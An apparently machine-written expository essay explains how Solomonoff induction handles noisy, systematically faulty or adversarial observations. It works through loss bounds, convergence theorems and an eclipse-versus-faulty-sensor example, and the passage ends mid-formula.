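# How Solomonoff induction copes with corrupted or adversarial observations

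## What does universal induction do with its observations?

Solomonoff induction, also called universal induction, is an idealised method for predicting the next item in a stream of observations. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published it in 1964. The method considers every explanation of the stream that a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines all the weighted explanations to make a prediction. No physical computer can carry it out in full, but its advocates treat it as a standard for judging the reasoning that people and machines can do. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) go further and say that it arguably solves the problem of formalising inductive inference.

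Real observations are often wrong. Thermometers drift, clerks miscopy numbers, and people sometimes edit log files for their own gain. A method that learns only from its observations has nothing else to check them against. How such errors affect it depends on details of the method that short summaries tend to leave out.

### Programs as hypotheses

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets up the basic problem as a long series of one-step forecasts. Bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. Restricting observations to bits is less limiting than it may seem. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, imagines a robot with a webcam that takes 60 frames a second. In binary, the frames form one enormous sequence, and "will the sun rise tomorrow?" becomes a question about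 how that sequence continues.

In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis is a program that prints a sequence. Comparing programs requires running them all on the same machine, so the theory uses a universal machine, which can imitate any other computer if it is first given a suitable string of instructions. The kind it uses reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, and never erases what it has written. A program can therefore keep printing forever, which suits a stream of observations with no fixed end.

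Now feed this machine random input, one fair coin flip per bit. Most inputs do nothing of interest. Some make the machine print a string x, perhaps followed by more. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

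A program for x is "minimal" if it no longer prints x when its last bit is removed. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program again for every string of unused bits that could be added to its end. The condition also ensures that the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most one, because no minimal program for x is the beginning of another, and Kraft's inequality gives this bound for any such set of strings. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves the inequality by assigning each string a slice of the unit interval, of width 2^(−length), and noting that the slices cannot overlap.

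After observing x, Solomonoff induction predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x0 and x1 are x with a 0 or a 1 added to the end.

In Solomonoff induction, every program that produces the observed data x contributes to a weighted sum, as Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. People often summarise the method as "find the shortest program that fits the data, and predict what it predicts", but that is a different method. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the shortest program counts for a lot, but two programs that are each one bit longer have the same combined weight. The longer programs stay in the sum until the data contradict them. If a surprising bit rules out the shortest program, someone who kept only that program has to search for a new one, whereas the mixture already contains all the others,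 with weights fixed before the first observation.

### A toy machine

Four programs are enough to show an update. Imagine a machine that can run only these:

| Program | Output | Length | Weight | After 1 | After 11 | After 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111111… | 3 bits | 4/32 | in | in | out |
| B | 101010… | 4 bits | 2/32 | in | out | out |
| C | 110110… | 5 bits | 1/32 | in | in | in |
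| D | 11, then nothing | 5 bits | 1/32 | in | in | out |

The first recorded bit is 1. All four programs print 1, so their weights don't change. For the second bit, A, C and D print 1 and have a combined weight of 6/32, while B prints 0 and has a weight of 2/32. The predicted probability of a 1 is therefore 75%. The second recorded bit is 1, which rules out B.

At the third bit, A prints 1 (weight 4/32), C prints 0 (weight 1/32), and D prints nothing because it is stuck in a silent loop. The surviving programs have a total weight of 6/32, but only 5/32 belongs to programs that print a third bit. Dividing by the full 6/32 gives 1 a probability of about 67% and 0 about 17%, with the remaining 17% assigned to neither.

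M has this defect in general. It is a *semimeasure*, a probability assignment whose values may add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. One could read the missing part as the probability that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg is unconvinced by such readings and thinks the semimeasure is mainly a formal necessity, the price of a class of hypotheses large enough to contain its own universal mixture. Solomonoff's repair was to rescale at every step so that the next bit's two probabilities add up to one. This gives *normalised M*, which is what the division formula above already computes. In the toy case it gives 80% for a 1 and 20% for a 0. Leike shows that normalised M never gives a string less probability than M does, so the loss guarantee below survives the rescaling. (For some questions about partly predictable sequences it matters a good deal which version one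 uses.)

The third recorded bit is 0. A goes out, favourite or not. C alone remains and predicts a 1.

An update only removes programs and rescales the weights of the rest by the same factor. Program A had four times the weight of program C before any data came in, and it still did after two bits.

### Where noise fits in

Everything so far has been deterministic: a program prints a 1 or it does not. Noise would seem to need something else, such as a hypothesis that says "1, with probability 0.9". There is a second way to write M that consists of exactly such hypotheses:

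M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over probabilistic hypotheses ν.

Here ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to the string x, and K(ν) is the *description length* of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The sum covers every ν for which a computer can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to ν's probabilities. These include all computable probability distributions.

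Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that the program sum and the mixture define the same class of priors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) restates their result and extends it to mixtures of mixtures. For a given machine, the program sum and the mixture agree up to a constant factor.

The program sum can represent probabilistic hypotheses because the programs' input comes from coin flips, which are its only source of chance. In the mixture, the hypothesis that each bit is a fair coin toss is one short hypothesis that gives every string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). In the program sum, the same hypothesis is a family of programs, each made up of a c-bit instruction, "copy the rest of the input to the output", followed by the n bits to copy. Exactly one member of the family prints any given string, and its weight is 2^(−(c+n)), which is 2^(−c) times 2^(−n). The family therefore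 behaves like a single probabilistic hypothesis with weight 2^(−c). Other kinds of chance work the same way, with the program reading extra input bits and turning them into errors at whatever rate the hypothesis specifies. Rathmanner and Hutter say that, roughly speaking, every probabilistic hypothesis lies in the convex hull of the deterministic ones, meaning that it is a weighted average of them.

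Universal induction needs no special treatment of noise, because the mixture already includes "this law, seen through a sensor that errs one time in ten" under both descriptions. This combined hypothesis has a smaller weight than the law alone, by an amount that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the sensor's errors.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Most of the guarantees rest on *dominance*, which means that for each hypothesis ν, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ν gives it. In the mixture form, this follows directly because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. In the program form, Young shows that it follows because the universal machine can imitate ν's machine. If an input makes ν's machine print x, then the same input, preceded by the K(ν) bits that make the universal machine imitate ν's machine, makes the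 universal machine print x too.

To turn dominance into a statement about prediction one needs a score. *Log loss* is the penalty, in bits, for having given the observed outcome probability p: the logarithm to base 2 of 1/p. A confident correct forecast costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their log losses add, and the total loss on a string x is just log 1/M(x). The bound then takes two lines:

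M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

log 1/M(x) ≤ log 1/ν(x) + K(ν)

So on any sequence, the total loss of universal induction exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most about that hypothesis's description length. On the toy machine, program C predicted 1, 1, 0 with certainty and lost nothing. The normalised mixture gave those bits probabilities of 100%, 75% and 20%, which multiply to 15%, so it lost 2.7 bits, less than C's length of five bits.

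The derivation makes no assumption about where x came from, so the result holds whether the source is physics, a broken instrument or an adversary. This makes it especially useful for reasoning about corrupted data. However, it only bounds M's performance relative to other predictors, so if every simple hypothesis does badly on a sequence, M may do badly too. It also concerns total loss, which doesn't guarantee convergence. Sterkenburg points out that a mixture can fail to converge on a sequence even when one of its predictors does converge.

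When some program of k bits prints the whole sequence, the bound becomes a limit on mistakes. That program has zero loss, so M's total loss is at most about k bits. The probability given to the wrong bit, 1 − p, is never more than the natural logarithm of 1/p, so these probabilities add up to at most about k ln 2, or 0.69k, over the infinite sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state the bound in this form in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. Leike gives an argument that is easier to picture. If one always guesses the likelier bit, a wrong guess means that the bit that arrived had probability at most one half, so M(x) at least halves. Since M(x) can never fall below 2^(−k), there can be at most about k wrong guesses.

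The probability of a surprise shrinks but never reaches zero, so a single wrong bit in a long regular record causes a finite loss. After n ones in a row, M still gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the description length of the number n. Rathmanner and Hutter note that, strangely, an exception is more likely after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "ones up to a million, then a zero" is a shorter program.

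Solomonoff's convergence theorem, published in 1978, covers sources that involve chance. Suppose the data come from a computable probability distribution μ. The theorem bounds the squared differences between M's probability for a 0 and μ's at each step. Their expected sum over all time is at most K(μ) ln √2 plus a constant, in the version that Bauwens and Kuznetsov give. (Rathmanner and Hutter have K(μ) ln 2, which is the same bound with the squares for both symbols counted.) The proof again starts from dominance, which limits M's total expected extra loss to K(μ) ln 2 in natural units. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on distances between distributions, then bounds the squared difference at each step by half the expected extra loss at that step.

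For a source that needs 1,000 bits to describe, the expected squared errors sum to at most about 347, ignoring a constant. M's probability can therefore be off by 0.1 or more at an expected total of at most about 35,000 steps, out of infinitely many. The error goes to zero with probability one.

The theorem also covers a source that changes its behaviour halfway through. It treats this as a single source whose description includes the change, and the longer description makes the bound larger. A sharper version applies after n observations, when the expected remaining error depends on how many bits it takes to describe μ to someone who has already seen the record. That number is small if the future resembles the past, but it may be nearly as large as it was at the start if an instrument is about to break in some complicated way.

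The convergence theorem depends on μ being computable, whereas the loss bound has no such condition. Sterkenburg distinguishes *reliability*, which means converging to the truth provided that nature is computable, from *optimality*, which means doing about as well as any rival whatever nature is like. The convergence theorem is a reliability result. M can still predict well in some cases where μ is incomputable. In Leike's example of a coin whose bias is an incomputable real number, M learns to predict well at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, because it dominates every coin with a rational bias and there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to the true bias. M may not do as well on a sequence built to be difficult.

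All of these results depend on the choice of universal machine, because description lengths do. Switching machines changes a description length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines. Sterkenburg stresses that this constant can be arbitrarily large across all possible machines. The guarantees are therefore weak for short records unless there is a reason to prefer some machines to others. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that natural machines have short translators, but concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

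The other caveat is that nobody can compute M. One can approach its value from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when it prints x, but one cannot know how much weight is still to come, because a program that has not printed x may still do so. The predictions are even harder to approximate, because they are ratios of such values, and a later estimate of a ratio may be further from the truth than an earlier one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for any computable predictor there is a computable sequence that defeats it, in which each bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Any computable approximation to universal induction therefore loses the guarantee of success on every computable sequence, and the theorems about corruption apply to the ideal predictor, not its approximations.

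### The record and what lies behind it

Solomonoff induction updates by plain conditioning, which treats every observed bit as certain. In the toy record, the mixture gave 80% to a 1 as the third bit, and a 0 arrived. If a loose wire caused the 0 and the signal was really a 1, the update still eliminates Program A, which was right about the signal. No later run of ones will bring it back because, as Leike notes, no evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability once it is zero. The formalism also gives an experimenter no way to record "0, but I'm only 90% sure I read the dial correctly".

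Treating the 0 in third place as certain is correct if the hypotheses are about the record, because the record does contain that 0, whether or not a loose wire produced it. It becomes a problem only when the hypotheses are taken to be about something other than the record.

Leike's treatment of "all ravens are black", a stock example in the philosophy of science, shows the gap between a claim about observations and a claim about the world. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all sequences in which the symbol for a non-black raven never occurs, so its probability drops to zero once that symbol appears. The symbol could come from a white raven or from a birdwatcher who ticked the wrong box. Either way, it refutes only the claim about symbols. The claim about birds can survive in a longer program that computes a world in which every raven is black and simulates a birdwatcher recording it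 who occasionally ticks the wrong box. Unlike the toy machine, which had no such program, the full universal machine has infinitely many.

The *observation channel* is the process that turns the state of the world into the recorded observation, including any fault or tampering. Universal induction represents this channel only inside its hypotheses, as code that some programs contain and others don't. It has no separate variable for the true value behind a recorded bit. In the theorem that M converges to μ, μ is therefore the process that generates the record, including any faults. A predictor could fully satisfy the theorem by forecasting a broken thermometer's readings exactly, whether or not it had the temperature right.

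Yudkowsky's dialogue recommends giving the predictor everything, down to the raw impulses from the retina, because an ideal Bayesian never expects to do worse by learning one more thing. That is true, but the Bayesian computes this expectation from its own prior, so it does not guarantee that a forged item will be harmless.

*Corruption* is any difference between the recorded observation and what a sound channel would have recorded. It comes in three kinds, and the guarantees apply differently to each. Random corruption happens by chance, as when static flips one bit in a hundred. If the world and the error rate are both computable, so is the process that generates the record, and the convergence theorem applies unchanged. Systematic corruption follows a rule, as when a thermometer always reads two degrees high or a camera has its red and green wires crossed. The theorem applies here too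 if the rule is computable. But a consistent rule leaves a regular record, and it is far from obvious that anything in that record would reveal the fault. Adversarial corruption is the work of someone who chooses the errors, possibly after seeing everything recorded so far and knowing exactly how the predictor works. These choices may follow no computable rule, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. The loss bound still holds, because it holds for every sequence, but the adversary can also affect how well any rival hypothesis does.

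## Can a simple theory survive by blaming the sensors?

Imagine a light sensor on a planet with no clouds and several small moons. The sensor works perfectly. It takes readings only by day, and records a 1 if sunlight reaches it and a 0 if not. Nearly every reading is a 1, but now and then a moon blocks the sun and the sensor records a 0.

At least two theories fit this record. The *sunshine theory*, which is false, is that the sun always shines by day and the sensor sometimes fails. The *eclipse theory*, which is true, includes the moons and their orbits and predicts every 0, but its program is D bits longer.

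Critics of universal induction have argued that it would stay with something like the sunshine theory however many eclipses took place. One of them compared the result to a crackpot scientist, who picks the simplest theory and distrusts any data that disagree with it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory that is 20 bits longer than its rival starts with about a million times less weight (2^20 = 1,048,576).
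2. Twenty bits can express very little. Serious theories may differ in length by thousands or millions of bits.
3. Real sensors do fail, so any sensible set of hypotheses includes some on which part of the record is wrong.
4. A false theory can therefore survive any mismatch with the record, provided that one adds "the sensor failed" to it.
5. That addition is short, so the false theory remains much shorter than the true one even with the addition.
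6. Universal induction will therefore favour the false theory, no matter how much contrary evidence comes in.

The first three steps are true. The problem may be even larger than step 2 implies, because changing the universal machine could add thousands of bits to either theory. The mistake is in step 5. Theph​rase "the sensor failed" is short, but the theory must also specify when the sensor failed, which takes more bits.

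### The cost of explaining away an observation

The usual reply to the argument is that a program has to print the record exactly. The first eclipse eliminates a program that prints only 1s. To survive, the program would have to contain an exception, such as "except for a 0 at position 4,711", and another for each later eclipse. Each exception makes the program longer and so reduces its weight. A list of past exceptions also doesn't help with future eclipses, because the program goes back to printing 1s after the last exception and the next eclipse eliminates it.

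Critics can reasonably reply that a hypothesis doesn't need to list the faulty readings. "Each reading is a 1 with probability 99%" is a single short hypothesis. A 0 recorded during an eclipse can't eliminate it, and it stays the same length however many 0s appear. Universal induction includes hypotheses like this one, so a simple theory can seemingly survive by blaming the sensors.

The two sides are talking about different kinds of hypothesis. A deterministic program has to grow longer as the exceptions accumulate, while a probability distribution can stay the same length but gives the record a smaller and smaller probability. Since the program sum and the mixture are two ways of writing the same prior, the penalty for the exceptions should be about the same in both, and one can check that it is.

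If k of n readings are 0s, there are C(n,k) ways to arrange them. Listing the positions of the zeros therefore takes log C(n,k) bits, with logarithms to base 2, plus at most log(n+1) bits to state k.

For the probabilistic version, suppose the sensor fails at random at a rate e. The hypothesis gives the record the probability e^k (1−e)^(n−k). If e matches the actual frequency of 0s, so that e = k/n, the log loss comes to n·h(e), where

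h(e) = e·log(1/e) + (1−e)·log(1/(1−e)).

The function h is the *binary entropy*, which here is the average loss per reading in bits. It is 1 when half the readings fail and falls towards zero as failures become rarer.

With ten 0s in 1,000 readings, the list costs 77.8 bits for the positions and about 10 for the number of exceptions, or 88 in all. The random-fault hypothesis costs 80.8 bits, plus a few more to specify the rate of 1%. The agreement becomes exact if one doesn't fix the rate in advance. Averaging the random-fault hypothesis over all rates from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives

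∫ e^k (1−e)^(n−k) de = 1 / ((n+1)·C(n,k)),

and the log loss for that probability is log C(n,k) + log(n+1), which is the cost of the list down to the last fraction of a bit.

A short hypothesis can posit random faults without listing them, but this saves no bits. The sunshine theory does best when the fault rate it posits matches the actual frequency of 0s. If it posits failures in 10% of readings when only 1% are 0s, its loss per reading rises from 0.08 bits to 0.18.

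### How long the false theory stays ahead

The eclipse theory predicts every reading with certainty, so it loses nothing as the record grows. The sunshine theory starts with 2^D times as much weight and loses h(e) bits per reading. After n readings, the ratio of its weight to that of the eclipse theory is

2^D × 2^(−n·h(e)).

The two are level when the exponents cancel, at

n = D / h(e).

The eclipse theory starts with a 20-bit handicap, which puts the odds against it at about a million to one. If eclipses darken 1% of the readings, the sunshine theory gives each 0 a probability of 1/100, while the eclipse theory gives it a probability of 1. Each eclipse therefore shifts the odds toward the eclipse theory by a factor of 100, and three eclipses roughly cancel the handicap. The penalties for length and for bad predictions both multiply, so a few bad predictions can offset a steep length penalty.

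A larger handicap takes longer to overcome. One critic asked readers to work out what happens when the true theory needs a megabit more than its rival. The table shows the calculation for that case (D = 1,000,000) and, for comparison, for D = 100.

| Share of readings that are 0s | Loss per 0, in bits | Readings until level, D = 100 | 0s by then | Readings until level, D = 1,000,000 | 0s by then |
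|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4.7 | 213 | 21 | 2.1 million | 213,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 1,240 | 12 | 12.4 million | 124,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.4 | 8,770 | 9 | 88 million | 88,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21.4 | 4.7 million | 5 | 47 billion | 47,000 |

(The loss per 0 is h(e)/e. It includes the small losses on all the 1s in between.)

At one reading per second, 12.4 million readings take about five months, and 47 billion take nearly 1,500 years. With D = 100, the waits are 21 minutes and 54 days.

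Rarer eclipses are each more informative, so the eclipse theory needs fewer of them to catch up. But the number needed falls slowly, because the loss per 0 grows only with the logarithm of 1/e. The gap between eclipses grows in proportion to 1/e, so the total number of readings needed grows without limit as eclipses become rarer. People sometimes answer the crackpot argument with the rule of thumb that a theory a megabit longer catches up after about a megabit of contrary data. That is the right order of magnitude when the simple theory fails about half the time. When failures are rare, the rule overstates the number of mismatches needed and badly understates the total amount of data.

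Once the two theories are equally probable, the odds soon turn heavily against the sunshine theory. Only ten more bits of evidence are needed to make them 1,000 to 1, which takes about 124 readings at the 1% rate. At one eclipse in a million readings it takes 470,000, still a small number compared with the 47 billion readings already taken.

This is consistent with the loss bound. While the sunshine theory has more weight, the mixture makes roughly the same forecasts as that theory and loses h(e) bits per reading. These losses add up to D bits by the time the two theories have equal weight, and the bound allows a total loss as large as the length of the eclipse theory's whole program. The bound limits the total loss, but not how long the predictor may take to incur it.

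The formula depends on two simplifications, which have opposite effects. One is that each reading is a single bit. If a camera replaces the light sensor, a failure hypothesis has to specify what the camera recorded as well as when it failed. If the faulty picture could be any of 2^1000 equally likely patterns, the sunshine theory needs an extra 1,000 bits for each eclipse. Even with D = 1,000,000, the eclipse theory then catches up after a little under 1,000 eclipses, whether these affect one picture in a hundred or one in a million. A more specific fault, such as "the camera sometimes adds a dark disc that moves across the sun", would take fewer bits, but it would also make the sunshine theory much more like an eclipse theory.

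The other simplification is that the 0s are scattered at random, whereas a real eclipse produces a run of them. Suppose that an eclipse begins every million readings and lasts for about 100 of them. If the sunshine theory treats every dark reading as a separate failure, it loses 1,473 bits per eclipse, and a megabit handicap lasts for about 680 eclipses. But sensors often fail for a stretch of time, and a few extra lines of code can express this. The theory then loses only about 29 bits per eclipse, 21 for the start of the failure and 8 for its duration, and the handicap lasts for about 34,000 eclipses.

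What counts, then, is how much better the true theory predicts than the false theory combined with the best cheap description of the faults. Improving that description lengthens the delay. (At the extreme, a fault that follows exactly the same timetable as the eclipses would leave nothing in the record to separate the two theories, and the one with the shorter program would stay ahead for good.)

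### Errors that really are random

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect sensor, which helps the eclipse theory. Real sensors are noisy, and critics have suggested that noise gives the simple theory an unfair advantage. A short theory with a lot of assumed noise would compete with a long theory with less, and the length penalty would determine which one wins.

Suppose first that the sensor reports the wrong value in 1% of readings, at random, and that no eclipses happen during the record. Both theories now need to include random faults, and both predict sunlight throughout. Each wrong 0 has a probability of 1/100 on either theory, so it lowers the log of both weights by 6.6 bits and leaves their ratio unchanged. The eclipse theory isn't penalized for failing to predict which readings will be wrong, since no other theory can predict that. Over a million readings, noise lowers the log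 of each weight by about 81,000 bits, which cancels in the ratio.

A mismatch changes the odds between two theories only if one theory predicts it better than the other. When they predict equally well, the length penalty decides between them, but few people would object to that.

Noise does have a less obvious effect when there are eclipses too. It makes them stand out less. If the sensor already produces false 0s in 1% of readings, an eclipse is a much smaller surprise for the sunshine theory than it would be with a reliable sensor. Let r be the rate of random errors and e the rate of eclipses. For the sunshine theory, readings now differ from sunlight at a combined rate of e + r − 2er, where the last term allows for eclipses that a random error hides. The eclipse theory gains

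h(e + r − 2er) − h(r)

bits per reading, which is always less than h(e) if r is between 0 and 1. With eclipses and errors each affecting 1% of readings, the wait for D = 1,000,000 rises from 12.4 million readings to 16.8 million. With one eclipse in a million readings and the same 1% of errors, it more than triples, from 47 billion to 154 billion. A sensor that is wrong half the time carries no information, and the wait becomes infinite.

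Encoding the noise takes the same number of bits under both theories, as defenders of universal induction say, but the noise also weakens the evidence that distinguishes them. Any method of inference has this problem, so a human astronomer with the same sensor would also need to observe more eclipses to tell the theories apart.

### Does an exact fit mean overfitting?

A related objection is that universal induction takes data that don't fit far too seriously, rather than ignoring them. It considers only programs that reproduce the past exactly, down to the noise in each camera frame. A model that follows every accident of its data tends to predict new data badly, a problem statisticians call *overfitting*. Critics say that good prediction resembles lossy compression, which discards unimportant detail, whereas universal induction depends on lossless compression, which keeps everything. They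 compare it to storing a noisy photograph as a large PNG file that preserves every pixel, when a JPEG could drop some of the detail, look nearly as good and take up far less space.

The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't support the objection. Any lossy format becomes lossless if a list of corrections is stored with the compressed picture. A program in the universal mixture can have the same structure, with one part for the regularities and another for the leftover noise. If the noise is truly random, the second part can't be compressed, so it adds about the same number of bits to every hypothesis and cancels out, as the sensor's static did. The difference in length then comes from the first part, so the mixture gives the most weight to the program that captures the regularities in the fewest bits.

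Solomonoff induction therefore already trades simplicity against fit, at a definite rate. Rathmanner and Hutter describe it as a combination of algorithmic information theory and the Bayesian framework, and in the Bayesian half a hypothesis gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to the data. In an example from a defender of the method, theory A is 100 bits longer than theory B, but its predictions are 5% closer to the measured values. The number of bits needed to describe an error to a given precision grows with the logarithm of the error's typical size, so B needs log 1.05, or about 0.07, more bits per measurement. After some 1,420 measurements, A has made up the 100 bits, and after another 95 or so it is 100 times as probable as B. The calculation is the same as in the eclipse example, with 0.07 in place of h(e).

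If A's extra 100 bits had only described chance patterns in the early data, its advantage would have stopped growing once new data came in, and might never have offset those bits. Universal induction guards against overfitting much as a statistician does by penalizing a model for each extra parameter.

The critic still objected that all scientific theories are simplifications, so strictly speaking they are all false. A theory full of made-up precision has a tiny chance of being exactly true, while a crude approximation has none. A method that selects for exact truth would therefore rank the made-up precision higher, even though the approximation is closer to reality.

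This would be a serious problem for a method that scored theories by their chance of being exactly right. But a scientific theory enters the mixture together with a distribution of errors, and its weight depends on the probability that the two together give to each measurement. A theory paired with unrealistically small errors gives very low probabilities. Suppose its errors are assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1%, when measurements typically miss its predictions by 5%. A typical measurement is then 50 standard deviations out and takes about 1,800 bits to encode. The approximation with a realistic 5% error takes only a few bits to encode the same measurement, so a single measurement would be enough for it to overtake the overly precise theory, even if that theory were 1,000 bits shorter.

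The objection is partly right about the deterministic programs. Some of them fit n random bits only by storing all n, and then predict badly, such as by predicting zeros forever. These programs matter because the fair-coin hypothesis also needs n bits to encode the data, so a program that stores the data needs only a few more, mainly to specify where the stored part ends. That takes about K(n) bits, the description length of the number n. These programs' share of the total weight is therefore 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. The share is small for most large n, and its sum over all n is finite, so the mixture overfits a little, but its total loss from overfitting is bounded.

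The convergence guarantee also covers predictions of the clean picture alone, so predicting the noise as well as possible doesn't make predictions of the picture worse. The picture with its noise smoothed away is a computable summary of the record. For any such summary, the mixture's distribution is at least as close to the true one as it is for full records, measured by expected extra log loss, because discarding detail can never make two distributions easier to tell apart.

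### If only the shortest program counted

Critics often justify the crackpot argument by saying that only the shortest program has much effect on the universal prior. A predictor that really did keep only the shortest program would give a string x the weight

m(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x)),

where ℓ(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Its forecast for the next bit comes from comparing m(x0) with m(x1). Marcus Hutter studied this predictor in 2003, and found that its behaviour depends on whether the source of the data involves chance.

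Suppose some program of L bits prints the whole record. As the record grows, the shortest program that fits it never gets shorter and never exceeds L bits. Since lengths are whole numbers, the length can increase at most L times. At every other step, some program of the current shortest length already predicted the bit that arrives. Hutter proved rapid convergence in this sense.

But another program of the same length may have predicted the opposite bit. Suppose there are 1,024 equally short programs. One prints 1s forever, and each of the others prints a single 0, at a different position from 1 to 1,023. The record is all 1s. At each of those 1,023 positions, the shortest programs disagree about the next bit, and the shortest-program predictor, after rescaling, gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. The full mixture takes into account how many programs predict each bit, so it gives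 0 a probability of 1/1,024 at the first position, 1/1,023 at the second, and so on. Over all 1,023 positions, the probabilities given to the wrong bit add up to about 6.5 for the mixture and more than 500 for the shortest-program predictor. With L bits available, there may be up to about 2^L such misleading programs. This is why Hutter could show only that the probability of the wrong bit eventually goes to zero, possibly very slowly.

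If the source does involve chance, the forecasts need not converge to the right probabilities. Because program lengths are whole numbers, m(x0) and m(x1) always differ by a factor that is a power of two. After rescaling, the likelier bit can have a probability of 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on, including 64/65 and 128/129. A sensor that is right 99% of the time falls between those last two, so the forecasts can never converge to 99%, however much data the predictor has.

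Keeping only the shortest program, though, changes little in the contest between the sunshine and eclipse theories. The shortest program that contains the sunshine theory must also contain the positions of the 0s, which takes about n·h(e) bits, so the eclipse theory still overtakes it at about n = D/h(e). If D is a million bits and e is 1%, the list of positions and the random-fault hypothesis differ by about 14 bits, which is less than two eclipses' worth. The predictor switches theories more abruptly because it can't give weight to both, but it switches at nearly the same time as a predictor that keeps every program.

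A predictor can avoid the trouble with powers of two by keeping only the probabilistic hypothesis that minimises its own description length plus its log loss on the record. This is a form of the *minimum description length* principle, which statisticians use with smaller sets of hypotheses. Jan Poland and Hutter proved in 2004 that its forecasts converge when the source is computable, whether or not chance is involved. Their bound on the total error is exponentially larger than Solomonoff's, growing with 2^K(μ) rather than K(μ). The cause is the same as with the 1,024 programs, since a predictor that follows one hypothesis at a time may have to follow each of them in turn until it fails. People who want a cautious predictor have good reason to keep the whole mixture, but the crackpot argument fails without the mixture.

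### When the delay matters

A definite amount of evidence will dislodge the false theory, so the argument is wrong that no amount would. But if the mismatches are rare, that evidence can take a very long time to accumulate. How much the delay matters depends on what the rare readings are about.

While the sunshine theory leads, the predictor's forecasts are nearly always right, so its log loss is low. But log loss doesn't measure how much an error matters. Suppose we replace the light sensor with a smoke detector that goes off once in a million readings, always because of a fire, and the sunshine theory with "there are no fires, and the detector is faulty". If the theory with fires in it is 100 bits longer, the two theories have equal weight after about five fires. If it is a million bits longer, that takes 47,000 fires. Each fire adds 20 bits to the predictor's log loss, the same as an equally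 unlikely surprise about the weather.

But a handicap of a million bits is less likely than it looks if the predictor has other evidence. D is the *extra* length of the true theory, beyond what the rest of the record already requires. Suppose a second instrument on the planet records the tides, which the moons raise. These readings arrive constantly, and no program predicts them well without the moons' orbits. Before long, every program with much weight includes the orbits, whatever it implies about the light sensor. Turning one of these programs into an eclipse theory takes only a short addition specifying that moons block light, so D might fall from a million bits to a few hundred. The delays are worst when only the rare mismatches bear on the missing part of the theory.

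The same reasoning applies to handicaps from an unlucky choice of universal machine. At a 1% rate of mismatches, a head start of 2^1000 lasts for only about 12,400 one-bit readings. A predictor that watches the world through a camera could receive that many in its first moments, before it had made any important decisions.

That reassurance assumes that the predictor can run the longer program. Ideal universal induction runs every program, but a physical approximation has to limit the programs' length or running time, and the loss bound then covers only the programs within the limit. If the sunshine theory runs within the time limit but the eclipse theory takes too long, the approximation will never consider the eclipse theory. It will always attribute eclipses to a faulty sensor, as the critics said.

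## Can it tell a faulty sensor from a surprising world?

The eclipse theory beats the sunshine theory because it predicts the readings better than any short description of a faulty sensor. But a faulty sensor and an unusual world sometimes produce exactly the same readings. When they do, universal induction can predict the readings very well, but the readings provide no evidence about which of the two produced them.

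Prediction is the easier half. Let W be a world, meaning a computable probability distribution over successive states of whatever is out there. Let C be an observation channel, meaning a computable rule that gives the probability of each recorded bit, depending on the states and the record so far. Together they fix a distribution over records:

μ(x) = Σ W(s) · C(x | s), summed over the possible histories s of the world.

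To write a program for μ, one can join the shortest program for W to the shortest program for C and add a fixed routine that does the sum. Therefore

K(μ) ≤ K(W) + K(C) + c,

where the constant c is the same for every world and every channel. The corrupted record comes from a computable process, so the convergence theorem covers it. If the world takes 1,000 bits to describe and the sensor's faults take another 200, the limit on the total expected squared error rises from about 347 to about 416, again ignoring a constant. This increase depends on how hard the fault is to describe and not on how many readings it spoils. Crossed wires in a camera affect every frame, but a few lines of code describe them.

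The true value of K(μ) can be far below the bound, because some of the worst faults make the record easier to predict. For example, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees produces a record of 20s, which takes a few bits to describe regardless of the weather.

In all these cases, the predictor learns μ. Rathmanner and Hutter note that convergence extends beyond the next bit to every event in the record's whole future, such as "this thermometer will never again read above 30". With the stuck thermometer, the predictor becomes nearly certain, correctly, that it never will, even though the summer could still be the hottest in a century. Hutter (2007) acknowledges in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the aim in the predictive setting is to predict the next symbol well, and that identifying the true environment is not part of it.

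### Programs that no observation can separate

Suppose a light sensor is meant to record 1 for light and 0 for dark. Two different programs could print the same bits as its record. Program P computes a world with a certain pattern of light and dark, and a sensor that reports it correctly. Program Q computes the inverted world, which is dark wherever the first is light, and a sensor that inverts every reading.

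By Bayes' rule, the odds between two programs after a record x are

(weight of P / weight of Q) × (P(x) / Q(x)),

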